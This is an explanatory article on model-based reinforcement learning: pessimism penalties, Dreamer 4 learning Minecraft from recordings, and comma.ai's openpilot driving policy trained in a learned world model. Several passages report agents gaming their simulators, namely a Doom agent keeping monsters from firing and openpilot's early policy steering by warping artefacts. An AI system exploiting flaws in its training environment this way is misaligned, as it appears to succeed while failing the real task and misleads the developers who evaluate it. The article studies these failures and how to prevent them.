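One defence against model error is to keep imagined rollouts short. If a rollout has a 1% chance of diverging from reality at each step, about 95% of rollouts are still accurate after 5 steps, but only 37% after 100. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts short rollouts from recorded situations, so the model only predicts a few steps ahead from a real starting point.

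However, short rollouts leave the effective horizon unchanged, because the value function still covers the later steps. Lowering the discount factor shortens it, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that this agrees with earlier advice from Jiang and colleagues to plan less far ahead when data are scarce. The agent then gives less weight to later consequences, which may be the ones that matter most.

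Another defence is to train several models, called an ensemble, and check where their predictions disagree. The models are usually networks with different random starting values. They tend to agree where the recordings are plentiful, because the same data constrain all of them, and to diverge where the recordings are thin. Disagreement can therefore warn of errors without access to the real environment, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, for instance because the same rare event is missing from all their training data. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that disagreement stays informative outside the recorded data under certain conditions, so this isn't guaranteed in general.

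Two methods from 2020 turned disagreement into pessimism. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The weight λ sets how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose one plan has a predicted score of 82 and an uncertainty of 25, and another has a score of 60 and an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 1, their penalised scores are 57 and 58, so the second plan ranks higher. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, is stricter. When the models' predictions for a step differ too much, it sends the rollout into a low-reward state it cannot leave.

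### Evidence for pessimism

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside an ensemble of five predictors and varied the penalty λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or could not walk at all. The robot walked well at λ = 1 and often stood still at λ = 2 or above.

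They then trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the robot, as shown in a video. The recordings came from an already competent controller and contained no falls, so the model only had to be accurate for ordinary walking, and the penalty discouraged the policy from leaving that range. People still specified a good deal by hand, including a ten-term reward formula, the penalty weight and a boundary that kept the robot in a safe area during data collection.

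*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeats the comparison of penalties and finds the same pattern. Without a penalty, the policy gets a higher imagined reward but visits states where the model's predictions are less certain. The gap between imagined and simulated results shrinks as the penalty grows. But a strong penalty also lowers the imagined reward, and a robot that stands still is easy to predict, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a better policy.

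The size of the penalty is harder to trust than its direction. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the uncertainty estimates in the code and trained model that Li and colleagues released. Disagreement ranked the errors well but greatly understated their size. Its rank correlation with the errors was 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect match. At the same horizon, only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected from well-calibrated estimates.

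Part of the reason is that the five predictors share most of their network, so they can disagree only about what the shared part passes on. The code also feeds the average prediction back to all five at every step, so their disagreement does not build up as the errors do. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

A larger λ can correct estimates that are too small by a constant factor, but not if that factor grows with the length of the rollout. Singh interprets MOPO's guarantee as requiring a penalty at least as large as the model's error at each step. These estimates were too small even at the first step, so they don't support that guarantee, although a good ranking can still help a policy avoid the riskiest states. Singh trained no policies and studied one robot with one gait, so how much these underestimates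 would harm a policy remains unknown.

The same tests support a different defence, which is to train the model on its own multi-step predictions. A model trained only from recorded states doesn't learn to continue from a slightly wrong one. On held-out recordings, a model trained on its own predictions had about a sixth of such a model's error at 368 steps and did better on all ten episodes, though it was slightly worse at a single step.

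### Evidence against pessimism

Pessimism can also keep an agent from discovering something better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot-machine arms. The recorded data cover only the first arm, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always pulls that arm, because its models disagree about the second. Over 100 pulls, it would win about 50 times. An agent that tries the second arm ten times and then keeps to the better one would win about 90 times if the second arm pays out 90% of the time. If the second arm pays out only 10% of the time, that agent would win about four fewer times than the pessimistic one.

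NEUBAY trains 100 models and treats each as a possible version of reality. Every imagined rollout uses one model from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can learn in these rollouts to infer which version it is in and adjust, then do the same in the real environment. Unlike MOPO-style training, which prepares for the bad possibilities, NEUBAY maximises the average result over all of them.

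NEUBAY subtracts no penalty, but it stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. Most of its rollouts are far longer than usual, often 64 to 512 steps. Ni and colleagues argue that long rollouts reduce overestimation because they rely less on the value function. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the value estimate carries 95% of its weight after 5 steps and about 8% after 256. Relying on the model's rewards for longer makes sense if they are more accurate than the value function.

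Their experiments support this. NEUBAY's average score was 80.1 on 12 benchmark datasets of simulated walking and running. When rollouts stopped at a much lower level of disagreement, one that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, the average fell to 22.5, and the estimated values were far above the policies' actual results. The average was almost unchanged with a small penalty, at 80.4, but a large one lowered it to 57.4.

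The results don't show that pessimism is unnecessary. NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The best pessimistic method had a higher average than NEUBAY on all four groups of tasks, by 83.6 to 80.1 on the first group and 64.9 to 28.8 on mazes. NEUBAY did well when the recorded behaviour was poor or varied. When the recordings showed decent behaviour but covered a narrow range, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. On one of those, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8, though penalties made it worse in the mazes.

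Outside benchmarks, recorded data often covers only a narrow range of competent behaviour, because companies and hospitals do not usually let a machine act at random. The slot-machine argument is also weaker in these settings. An agent can find out that an unfamiliar action is bad only by trying it, and ten attempts at an unfamiliar manoeuvre in traffic can do far more harm than ten losing pulls on a slot machine.

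Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which is common practice in these benchmarks. Li and colleagues also needed tests outside the model to see that a penalty weight of 1 worked better than 0.5. Both approaches therefore depend on testing outside the model, which training inside it is supposed to reduce.

Some methods vary the imagined training episodes instead of penalising uncertainty. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) give episodes random lengths so that the agent can't exploit a fixed ending. They also return more often to starting points where results were better than the value function predicted. Their agents, trained only in a learned model, outperformed earlier methods on unfamiliar levels of procedurally generated video games. Like the random draws in the Doom experiment, this variation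 makes a policy less dependent on one particular feature of the model, but it can't produce events the model never learned.

### Whether a capable agent can do without a world model

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy already contains the information needed to predict its environment. Training such an agent's policy directly, without a separate world model, therefore does not avoid these difficulties.

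The proof extracts the agent's predictions from its choices. A questioner offers the agent two goals it can't reach together, and its first action shows which one it is pursuing. A competent agent usually pursues the goal it is more likely to reach, so each choice gives some information about the probabilities in the environment. A suitable series of choices yields an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.

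Let P be the true probability of one such outcome, n the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and f its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error of the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − f)])

For n = 101 and f = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when P is 0.5. Longer sequences of subgoals or fewer failures make the estimate more accurate. In experiments with an artificial environment of 20 states, the extracted model improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

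The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent need not contain a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its behaviour. The theorem also excludes a policy for one narrow task, such as dodging fireballs, because it concerns agents that can pursue many goals. It assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

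The theorem's error bound is also too loose for rare events. With the same n and f, an outcome with a true probability of 0.001 can have an error of up to 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a broadly capable agent that has learned nothing about an event that happens once in a thousand steps. A world model that omitted that event would have an error of 0.001, about twice what the safe-horizon formula allows at a horizon of 100.

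Richens and colleagues conclude that developers of general agents can't avoid the problem of learning how the world behaves, which removes a main reason for avoiding explicit world models. Developers still don't have to build a separate model, because direct training could produce the same knowledge inside the policy, though it is harder to examine there. Engineers can check a separate model's predictions against new recordings before any policy acts on them, and can reuse the model when the goal changes. But a policy trained inside that model learns from the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. If the policy pursues goals competently within the model, the extraction method would recover the model's account of the world, including its errors.

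## Learning to reach diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in September 2025, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. New experience therefore couldn't correct errors in its world model, so the researchers had to limit the damage from those errors in other ways. When they ran the agent in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in nine episodes out of ten but found a diamond in fewer than one in a hundred.

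In Minecraft, the player explores a randomly generated landscape of blocks, gathers materials and crafts tools. To get a diamond, the player chops wood, makes a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with it, makes a stone pickaxe, mines iron ore, smelts the ore in a furnace, makes an iron pickaxe and then digs deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 per second. Dreamer 4 has to choose all of these actions from the screen image alone.

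### Three phases of training

The first phase trains the world model. One network compresses each video frame, and a second predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Together they have about 2 billion parameters, roughly 300 times as many as the Doom model. To produce a frame, the second network starts from random noise and removes it in four passes, while similar video models typically need 64 or more. As a result, the model runs slightly faster than the game on a single graphics processor.

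Small errors tend to build up when a model generates a long video frame by frame. Hafner and colleagues reduced this by training the network to predict the clean frame directly, instead of the direction from the noise to the frame. They also added a little noise to the earlier frames so the model learns to tolerate imperfections in its own output. These and other design changes lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 306 to 57, with 48 hours of training in both cases.

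The second phase adds a policy and a reward model to the same network, along with an input that names the current task, such as mining a log. The policy learns to predict the human player's next action, and the reward model learns to predict when the player completed the task. After this phase, the policy is a behaviour clone that can follow a task prompt.

In the third phase, the researchers add a value function and train it and the policy on experience simulated by the world model. The rest of the network stays frozen.

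### Safeguards against the model's errors

The world model is most trustworthy for the kinds of actions that people took in the recordings, so training penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the behaviour clone. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the clone chooses one 40% of the time. If the policy chooses it 50% of the time, the penalty in the training objective is about 0.006. If the clone chooses the action only 1% of the time, the penalty for raising it to 50% is about 0.48, roughly 80 times as much. The policy can therefore shift easily between actions people commonly take, but strong evidence is needed to make it adopt one they almost never take.

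Unlike the penalties in MOPO and MOReL, this one doesn't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty. But it may prevent the agent from learning a strategy better than any in the recordings. Staying close to the recordings also doesn't help if they are misleading, as hospital records can be.

Another safeguard is that Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage, which is the estimated return of an imagined rollout minus the value function's estimate. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, which led to better results than expected, and lowers the probability of the others. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule so that tasks with large returns would not dominate training. It also means that a large overestimate changes the policy no more than a slight one, although an error in the sign still changes it in the wrong direction.

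Ignoring the size of the advantage could be a problem where rare outcomes are very bad. If an action turns out one point better than expected nine times in ten and 20 points worse the tenth time, its average advantage is −1.1, so REINFORCE would tend to make it less likely. Training that uses only the sign counts nine results in the action's favour and one against, and may make it more likely.

The choice of training data also keeps the world model from overestimating how often players succeed. Half of each training batch is ordinary play, and the other half is sequences in which the player completed one of the tasks. The behaviour clone learns from the successful sequences, but the world model learns its predictions only from ordinary play. If players found iron on 30% of their trips into a cave, a model trained only on the successful trips would predict iron every time, and a policy trained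 inside that model would not learn to choose between caves.

Hafner and colleagues also hid the task from the part of the network that predicts the next frame. In the recordings, a player whose task is to mine a diamond usually ends up with one. A world model given the task might learn to predict diamonds from the task itself rather than from the player's actions. With the task hidden, the policy can influence the predicted future only through its actions.

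These are sensible precautions, but the published comparisons do not remove them one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Results in the real game

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes in the actual game. Each 60-minute episode began in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which four of the agents obtained each item. The first two columns of figures are for Dreamer 4's policy before and after training in imagination. The other two agents are a behaviour clone trained from scratch and a clone built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on large amounts of text and images.

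| Item | Dreamer 4 before | Dreamer 4 after | Gemma 3 clone | Clone from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 | 76.7 | 53.8 |
| Iron ore | 62.9 | 66.7 | 46.3 | 26.5 |
| Furnace | 51.1 | 58.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training in imagination made little difference to the early items, which the policy already obtained almost every time. It helped more with later items, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. In successful episodes, the average time to obtain an iron pickaxe also fell, from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

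However, much of Dreamer 4's lead came before any practice. The clone trained from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, while the clone that started from the pretrained world model did so in 16.9%. Learning to predict video apparently gave the network an understanding of the game that also helped it copy players. The pretrained network had also seen more of the recordings, so some of the difference may come from the extra data.

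The 0.7% for diamonds represents seven episodes. The policy found none before training in imagination, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. If both versions had been equally good at finding diamonds, there would have been a 1 in 128 chance that the version trained in imagination found all seven. Still, the agent found a diamond in only about 2% of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe, even though most of the hour usually remained. Hafner and colleagues do not explain this drop. The agent may forget which tunnels it has searched, or the recordings may contain too few diamond hunts to learn from.

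A long chain of subtasks makes high reliability difficult, because an agent that usually succeeds at each subtask can still fail at most of its long tasks. If an agent completed each of 23 subtasks 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all of them only 31% of the time. Dreamer 4's failures are not spread so evenly.

The results also don't show how much the policy exploited errors in its model. In the Doom experiment, such exploitation showed up as a gap between imagined and real scores. Hafner and colleagues state on their project page that the reward model accurately recognises success in imagined scenes, but they give no imagined success rates to compare with the real ones.

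### A human player inside the model

A person also tested the world model separately by playing inside it. The player received a starting image and a task, such as digging a pit, building a wall or riding a boat, and used the mouse and keyboard while the model generated the screen. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier learned model of Minecraft, and none in another model called Lucid. Oasis tended to finish structures on its own, so a few blocks placed by the player soon turned into a large building.

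This is a more demanding test than predicting held-out recordings, because the player can do things that nobody did from that starting point. But a person trying to build a wall isn't looking for errors in the world model, so 16 ordinary tasks could miss some that reinforcement learning would exploit.

The player also found errors that matter for the diamond task. Items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The model can use only the last 9.6 seconds, so anything out of view for longer may look different when the player turns back. Earlier models were limited to 1.6 seconds at most. Hafner and colleagues say their model is far from a full clone of the game, mainly because of its short memory and unreliable inventory.

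### How many action labels the model needed

Most internet video shows what happened but not which buttons anyone pressed. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained versions of the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 100% on a measure of visual structure. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

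The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to new surroundings. In another test, it received actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It saw the game's two other dimensions, which look very different, only in video without actions. In those dimensions, it reached 76% and 80% on the same two measures.

These tests covered less than a second of generated video at a time, and they concern the world model rather than the finished agent. A behaviour clone still needs recorded actions to copy, and all of the diamond agent's data included them. The results do suggest that a robot's world model could learn mostly from ordinary video. Hafner and Yan have since founded Embo, which is pursuing this for humanoid robots. Its approach starts with a world model that learns by predicting internet video, according to *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises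 $110 Million Seed* (Faisal, 2026).

### The plan that people wrote

Hafner and colleagues chose the 20 tasks for Dreamer 4, which include mining a log, crafting a stone pickaxe and opening a furnace. They took the rewards from the event log that came with the recordings, so the agent gets a reward when the log would show that it had completed the current task. No one wrote rules for how to do the tasks.

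They also wrote the plan for reaching a diamond. During the test, the agent receives a fixed sequence of 25 prompts with target counts, starting with ten logs, 20 planks and a crafting table and ending with an open-ended instruction to mine diamonds. The policy fills in some missing steps itself. For example, the sequence goes straight from crafting a furnace to crafting iron ingots, so the policy has to place the furnace and smelt the ore unprompted.

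The agent needs this help because its effective horizon is about 333 steps, as in Dreamer 3, or 17 seconds of play. An experienced player takes 20 minutes to get a diamond, so Dreamer 4 did not learn to chop wood for the sake of one. Lengthening the horizon would be difficult because the safe-horizon formula already allows hardly any model error at 333 steps.

The task prompts make a large difference. Before training in imagination, the policy made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes with prompts, while a version trained and run without them did so in 38.4%. For the iron pickaxe, the figures were 16.9% and 0.1%. The agent learns how to do each subtask, but its success at the whole task depends on an order that people supplied. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such intermediate goals automatically as future work.

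### Dreamer 3 and practice in the real game

Dreamer 3 had already found diamonds without human recordings or a fixed order of subtasks. It could practise in the real game, which Hafner and colleagues had made easier to control.

| | Dreamer 3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in the real game | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Human recordings | None | 2,541 hours |
| Observations | Small image, inventory, health and hunger | Larger image only |
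| Controls | 25 actions, including one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Breaking blocks | Speeded up | Normal speed |
| Rewards | 12 milestone items, plus small changes for health | Completion of 20 tasks |
| Order of subtasks | Left to the agent | Fixed sequence of 25 prompts |

Dreamer 3 found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, but it needed easier controls than the normal game's. At normal speed, breaking a block of wood can require holding a button for 400 steps. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do this with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Dreamer 4 could use the normal controls because it learned from thousands of hours of recordings of people playing, which included examples of holding the button down.

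Another difference is that Dreamer 3 can correct its world model by playing the game during training. If the model wrongly predicts that a wooden pickaxe can mine iron ore, Dreamer 3 would try this in the game and get nothing, and the failure would become training data. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings, which might contain few examples of this failure because skilled players don't try it. Dreamer 4 could then practise the mistake throughout its training, and the error would show up only in the final test. The pull towards recorded behaviour makes this less likely, because players rarely use a wooden pickaxe on iron ore.

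### Replications and the effect of scale

Three projects by other developers reproduce parts of Dreamer 4, but none repeats the diamond result. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes an open version of the Minecraft world model, released in July 2026 without the code for training an agent in it. *Dreamer-MC*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers another Minecraft world model, with code for running it but not for training it. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, on the same site, covers all the phases, including practice in imagination, but its trained agent performs only the simple task of catching a ball in a cup.

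*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Dreamer 3 whose world model learns to predict the next compressed representation instead of rebuilding the image. The agent matched or exceeded Dreamer 3 on a standard set of simulated control tasks. Evidently, a world model doesn't always need to rebuild the image, which led Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor to use capacity on brick patterns.

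Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two other environments. The larger versions scored higher and needed less practice. But Dreamer 3 keeps collecting new experience as it trains, so these results don't show whether larger models would reduce the remaining errors when the recordings are fixed.

*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari* (Kim, 2026) tested that case on 26 Atari games. For each game, Kim trained separate world models, ranging from about 6 million to 300 million parameters, on a fixed set of 100,000 recorded steps. The recordings began with random actions, and an expert policy gradually took over. Kim mixed random and expert play because a model trained only on expert play typically breaks down once the agent strays slightly from the expert's path.

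In 12 games, predictions of held-out recordings improved steadily as model size increased. In six, size made little difference. In another six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, larger models predicted worse because they fitted the training recordings almost perfectly but generalised less well. In the last two, predictions first got worse and then improved as size increased.

Training one model on all 26 games removed the harm from making models larger. Once this shared model was large enough to fit its training data, increasing its size to as much as about 1.2 billion parameters did not worsen its predictions in any game. The variety of games seems to have protected it against overfitting. At the same size, though, models trained on a single game were more accurate.

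Kim also trained policies inside the best single-game models and ran them in the real games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the median score was 0.77. In Amidar, where larger models had predicted worse, a policy trained in a 12-layer model did significantly better than one trained in a 48-layer model. Choosing a larger model without checking it on held-out recordings can therefore lead to worse decisions, at least when data are scarce.

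How well the recordings cover a situation may matter more than the size of the model. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model, built largely like Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks and examined its prediction errors. Sometimes it replaced an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one it had seen in training, ignored the agent's actions, or made the ball in Pong jump back into play after a point. The errors were concentrated in situations that the recordings rarely covered. A larger model trained on the same recordings would have no more information about those situations, though it might not make the same mistakes.

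Hansen and Wang also propose warning signs for finding these gaps. One is how much the predicted next frame changes when the model starts from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out sequences, this and two other signs rose with the actual error. Hansen and Wang then used the signs to choose which actions to try in the live environment, so that new recordings would cover the model's weak spots. As few as 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an environment it had never seen. This remedy requires some contact with the real environment. Dreamer 4 trained without any, but Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective practice in the game.

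## A driver-assistance system trained in a learned simulator

A driving policy trained in a learned world model now steers cars on public roads, where its failures, unlike Dreamer 4's, can hurt people. comma.ai sells a $999 windscreen device that runs openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. According to 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), the device monitors the road with cameras, plugs into the car's control network, and steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own controllers. On some car models it only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control handles the speed. A human driver has to supervise it at all times.

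Release 0.11 came out on 17 March 2026, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*. Comma's announcement, *openpilot 0.11*, says that, as far as the company knows, its new driving policy is the first robotics agent trained fully in a learned simulation to reach real users. The policy learns by copying driving plans that the world model proposes, not by maximising a reward as Dreamer does.

### From re-rendered footage to generated video

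comma always wanted openpilot to learn from recordings of people driving, but simple behaviour cloning did not work. George Hotz, the company's founder, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that an early clone drove for about ten seconds and then drifted. For years, openpilot detected the lane lines and followed a hand-written rule to stay between them. Hotz calls lane lines comma's "original sin", partly because they have no clear definition for a network to learn.

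To learn to recover without lane lines, a policy needs practice from positions the human driver was never in, and comma provided that practice with a simulator that re-renders real footage. The first version warped each video frame as if the whole scene lay flat on the road. A later version estimates the distance to everything in the frame, moves the camera to a new position, and redraws the scene from there. According to *Autonomy* (Schäfer, 2024), an account by the head of comma's driving research, comma released a policy trained in simulation that could steer without lane lines in March 2021, and made this the default in July 2022.

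Re-rendering has limits that more computing power doesn't remove. The blog post *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, which accompanies comma's 2025 paper of the same name, lists several. The simulator has to invent whatever the original camera could not see, and it handles reflections badly, especially at night. Other road users follow their recorded paths, so a driver in the next lane never reacts when the policy swerves towards them. Errors also grow with distance from the recorded position, so comma usually kept the simulated car within four metres of it.

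That range was too small for learning speed control. A car that should be doing 100 km/h but is doing 80 falls more than five metres behind the recording every second. The policies therefore got little training in speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed, and did not reliably hold one on motorways.

comma replaced the old simulator in two stages.

| Release | Video the policy trains on | Source of the plan it copies |
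|---|---|---|
| 0.9.0 (2022) | Re-rendered footage | The human driver's path, partly through a hand-tuned planner |
| 0.10 (2025) | Re-rendered footage | The learned world model |
| 0.11 (2026) | Video generated by the world model | The learned world model |

The hand-tuned planner worked out how to get from the car's current position to the path a human would take. According to the release announcement, *openpilot 0.10*, it needed careful adjustment to be neither too aggressive nor too timid. That release removed the planner from steering and from the experimental speed control. The second stage took longer than comma expected. Schäfer had hoped to ship a policy trained in generated video by the end of October 2024.

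### How the world model shows a recovery

The world model in release 0.11 has about 2 billion parameters. comma trained it on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving video, 16 times as much as Dreamer 4 had for Minecraft. One network compresses the images from two road-facing cameras into 16,384 numbers. A second network generates the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the car's movement, by removing noise in 15 passes. Each second of simulated driving has five frames, and one graphics processor generates about 12 frames per second, so the simulation runs at more than twice real speed.

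The world model also has to show the policy what to do, so comma gave it an extra output, the plan head, that predicts the path the car should take. The plan head learns from the paths of human drivers. A driver 10 cm from the centre of a lane will most likely keep going straight, so a model that predicts human driving will predict going straight too. The world model would then drift in the same way as a behaviour clone.

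Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* by also giving the world model part of the recorded future, a technique they call future anchoring. In release 0.11, the model receives two seconds of past video and one second of video from later in the drive, and generates up to seven seconds in between. Suppose the recorded car is in the centre of its lane at the later moment, and the simulator has pushed the simulated car half a metre to the left. Because the later video shows where the car has to end up, the model's video and plan both bring the car back. If five seconds remain, the plan moves the car to the right by an average of 10 cm per second.

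The policy is a much smaller network. During training, a recent version of it drives in the generated video, the world model produces a plan from each position the car reaches, and the policy learns to reproduce those plans. The world model bases its plans partly on future frames from the recording, but the policy sees only the past two seconds, so it has to infer the plans from the road it can see.

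This is on-policy training, but it is still imitation, with no reward model or value function. Training only compares the openpilot policy's response with the proposed plan, so the policy is not rewarded for making the imagined road easier. This rules out the kind of model exploitation seen in the Doom experiment, where the agent improved its score by keeping the monsters from firing.

Imitation also has drawbacks. A measure of distance from a human-like plan doesn't by itself penalise a 20 cm error beside a lorry more than the same error on an empty road. Anchoring the simulation to future frames may also make mistakes have too few consequences. In one of comma's examples, a traffic light turns green because it is green in the future frames. Nearly all recorded drives end safely, so the generated video tends towards a safe ending even when the policy has made a serious mistake. The policy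 can learn how to return to a good path, but it probably learns little about the consequences of failing to do so.

A teacher that has more information than its student can also demonstrate actions the student has no way to predict. If the recorded driver moved left to reach an exit, the teacher can see the move in the future frames, but the student may find no sign of it in the road ahead. openpilot reduces this problem by giving the policy a separate input that indicates when the driver wants to turn or change lanes. *LEAD* (2025) addresses the same mismatch in a different driving system, whose teacher had access to the simulator's exact map. Limiting what the teacher could see was one of the changes that improved the student's driving.

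### Better driving from worse predictions

Goff and colleagues compared a plain behaviour clone with a policy trained in the world model. They measured how closely each predicted the paths in recorded human drives, then let each drive in simulation, where its mistakes affected what it saw next.

| | Behaviour clone | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.394 |
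| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The policy that drove much better was about 9% worse at predicting what people did. This can happen because the two tests measure different skills. In the recordings, a human has already kept the car on a good path, and the network only has to predict what comes next. When it drives, it also has to handle the results of its own small errors.

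On a straight road, wind and steering errors might push the car about 5 cm to one side or the other every second. A clone that always predicts "straight on" never corrects these pushes, so its typical drift grows to 50 cm after 100 seconds and a metre after 400. A policy that removes half of its offset every second stays within about 6 cm of the centre most of the time, however long the drive lasts.

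The clone and the correcting policy can both be tested on a recording of a person who drives steadily 10 cm from the centre. The clone's prediction is exactly right. The correcting policy predicts that the car will have moved 5 cm towards the centre a second later, which is scored as an error even though this correction is what makes it a good driver. A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy on recordings would choose the clone, which leaves the lane.

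Tests on recordings remain useful for finding gross mistakes, but other developers have also found that they miss dangerous behaviour. NVIDIA tested its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult recorded samples and then let it drive in 913 reconstructed scenes. The simulated drives revealed collisions and near misses that the scores on recordings had not. However, a simulated driving test depends on the quality of its simulator, and a policy can learn to pass it for the wrong reasons.

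### Cheating with simulator artefacts

comma met this problem in its earliest simulator, which warped real video to make it look as if the car had moved sideways. When the simulated car was exactly on the human driver's path, the video needed no warping. When the car was off the path, the picture was distorted, and the direction of the distortion showed which way the car had gone.

The policy learned to detect the distortion and steer to remove it, which was easier than learning where people drive by looking at the road. This worked very well in the simulator because it always led back to the human's path. Real cameras produce no such distortion, so on the road the policy behaved as though it was always in the right place and never corrected its drift. Although its simulated driving looked excellent, it had learned no more about recovery than a behaviour clone.

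comma's remedy was to limit how much information could pass from the part of the network that processes images to the part that chooses the path. The image-processing part learns from real, unwarped footage. If it can pass on only a little, it has to favour information that helps predict human driving, and there is no warping in that footage to report. An early version penalised the amount of information on average. For the 2022 release, comma set a definite upper limit by adding random noise to the numbers passed on, as *openpilot 0.9.0* explains.

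Information theory gives the limit for each number as

½ log₂(1 + S) bits

where S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, each number can carry at most ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, so 700 such numbers can carry 700 bits. comma chose a limit of about 700 bits per frame. By comparison, the pair of images that the current world model compresses contains about 1.6 million bits before compression.

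The limit must be low enough to keep the artefacts out but high enough to preserve the detail of the road that the policy needs to drive well. According to comma's release notes, *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.0*, 700 bits is ten times the previous amount, and the increase made the model much more accurate.

In principle, 700 bits is still more than enough to encode warping that a policy could exploit, since distinguishing 16 levels of sideways warping takes only 4 bits. The method works because training on real footage does not reward the network for encoding warping, which makes such encoding unlikely but does not rule it out. For this reason, comma also tested its policies in simulators that estimate depth in different ways. A policy that relies on the artefacts of one method should do worse when the artefacts change.

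With release 0.11, comma went further and claimed that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than its simulator. The claim draws on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that an agent is always too small to represent everything about its world. A small policy could not learn everything about how a 2-billion-parameter world model works. A larger world model trained on more data also produces more realistic images.

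However, a policy can cheat without understanding the whole simulator if it finds one regular feature that gives away the answer. The Doom controller exploited a world model with over 5,000 times as many parameters as the controller, and the exploitability theorem offers no protection based on size alone. These cases involve agents that maximise a score, so they don't prove that a policy trained by imitation will cheat, but they do show that making a policy smaller than its simulator is not enough in general to prevent cheating.

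Schäfer himself was more careful in 2024, when he expected a generated simulator to still have artifacts, but "less predictable" ones that would be harder to exploit. He also pointed out that comma trained its world model to predict only one step at a time, so long simulations could diverge.

The world model also makes errors. Goff and colleagues acknowledge that when the simulator commands the car to move sideways, the generated video shows less movement than commanded. The re-rendering simulator had reproduced this movement with exact geometry. Since then, comma has improved the match by making the commanded movement influence the video more strongly, and it checks the match with a separate network that estimates the car's position from the images.

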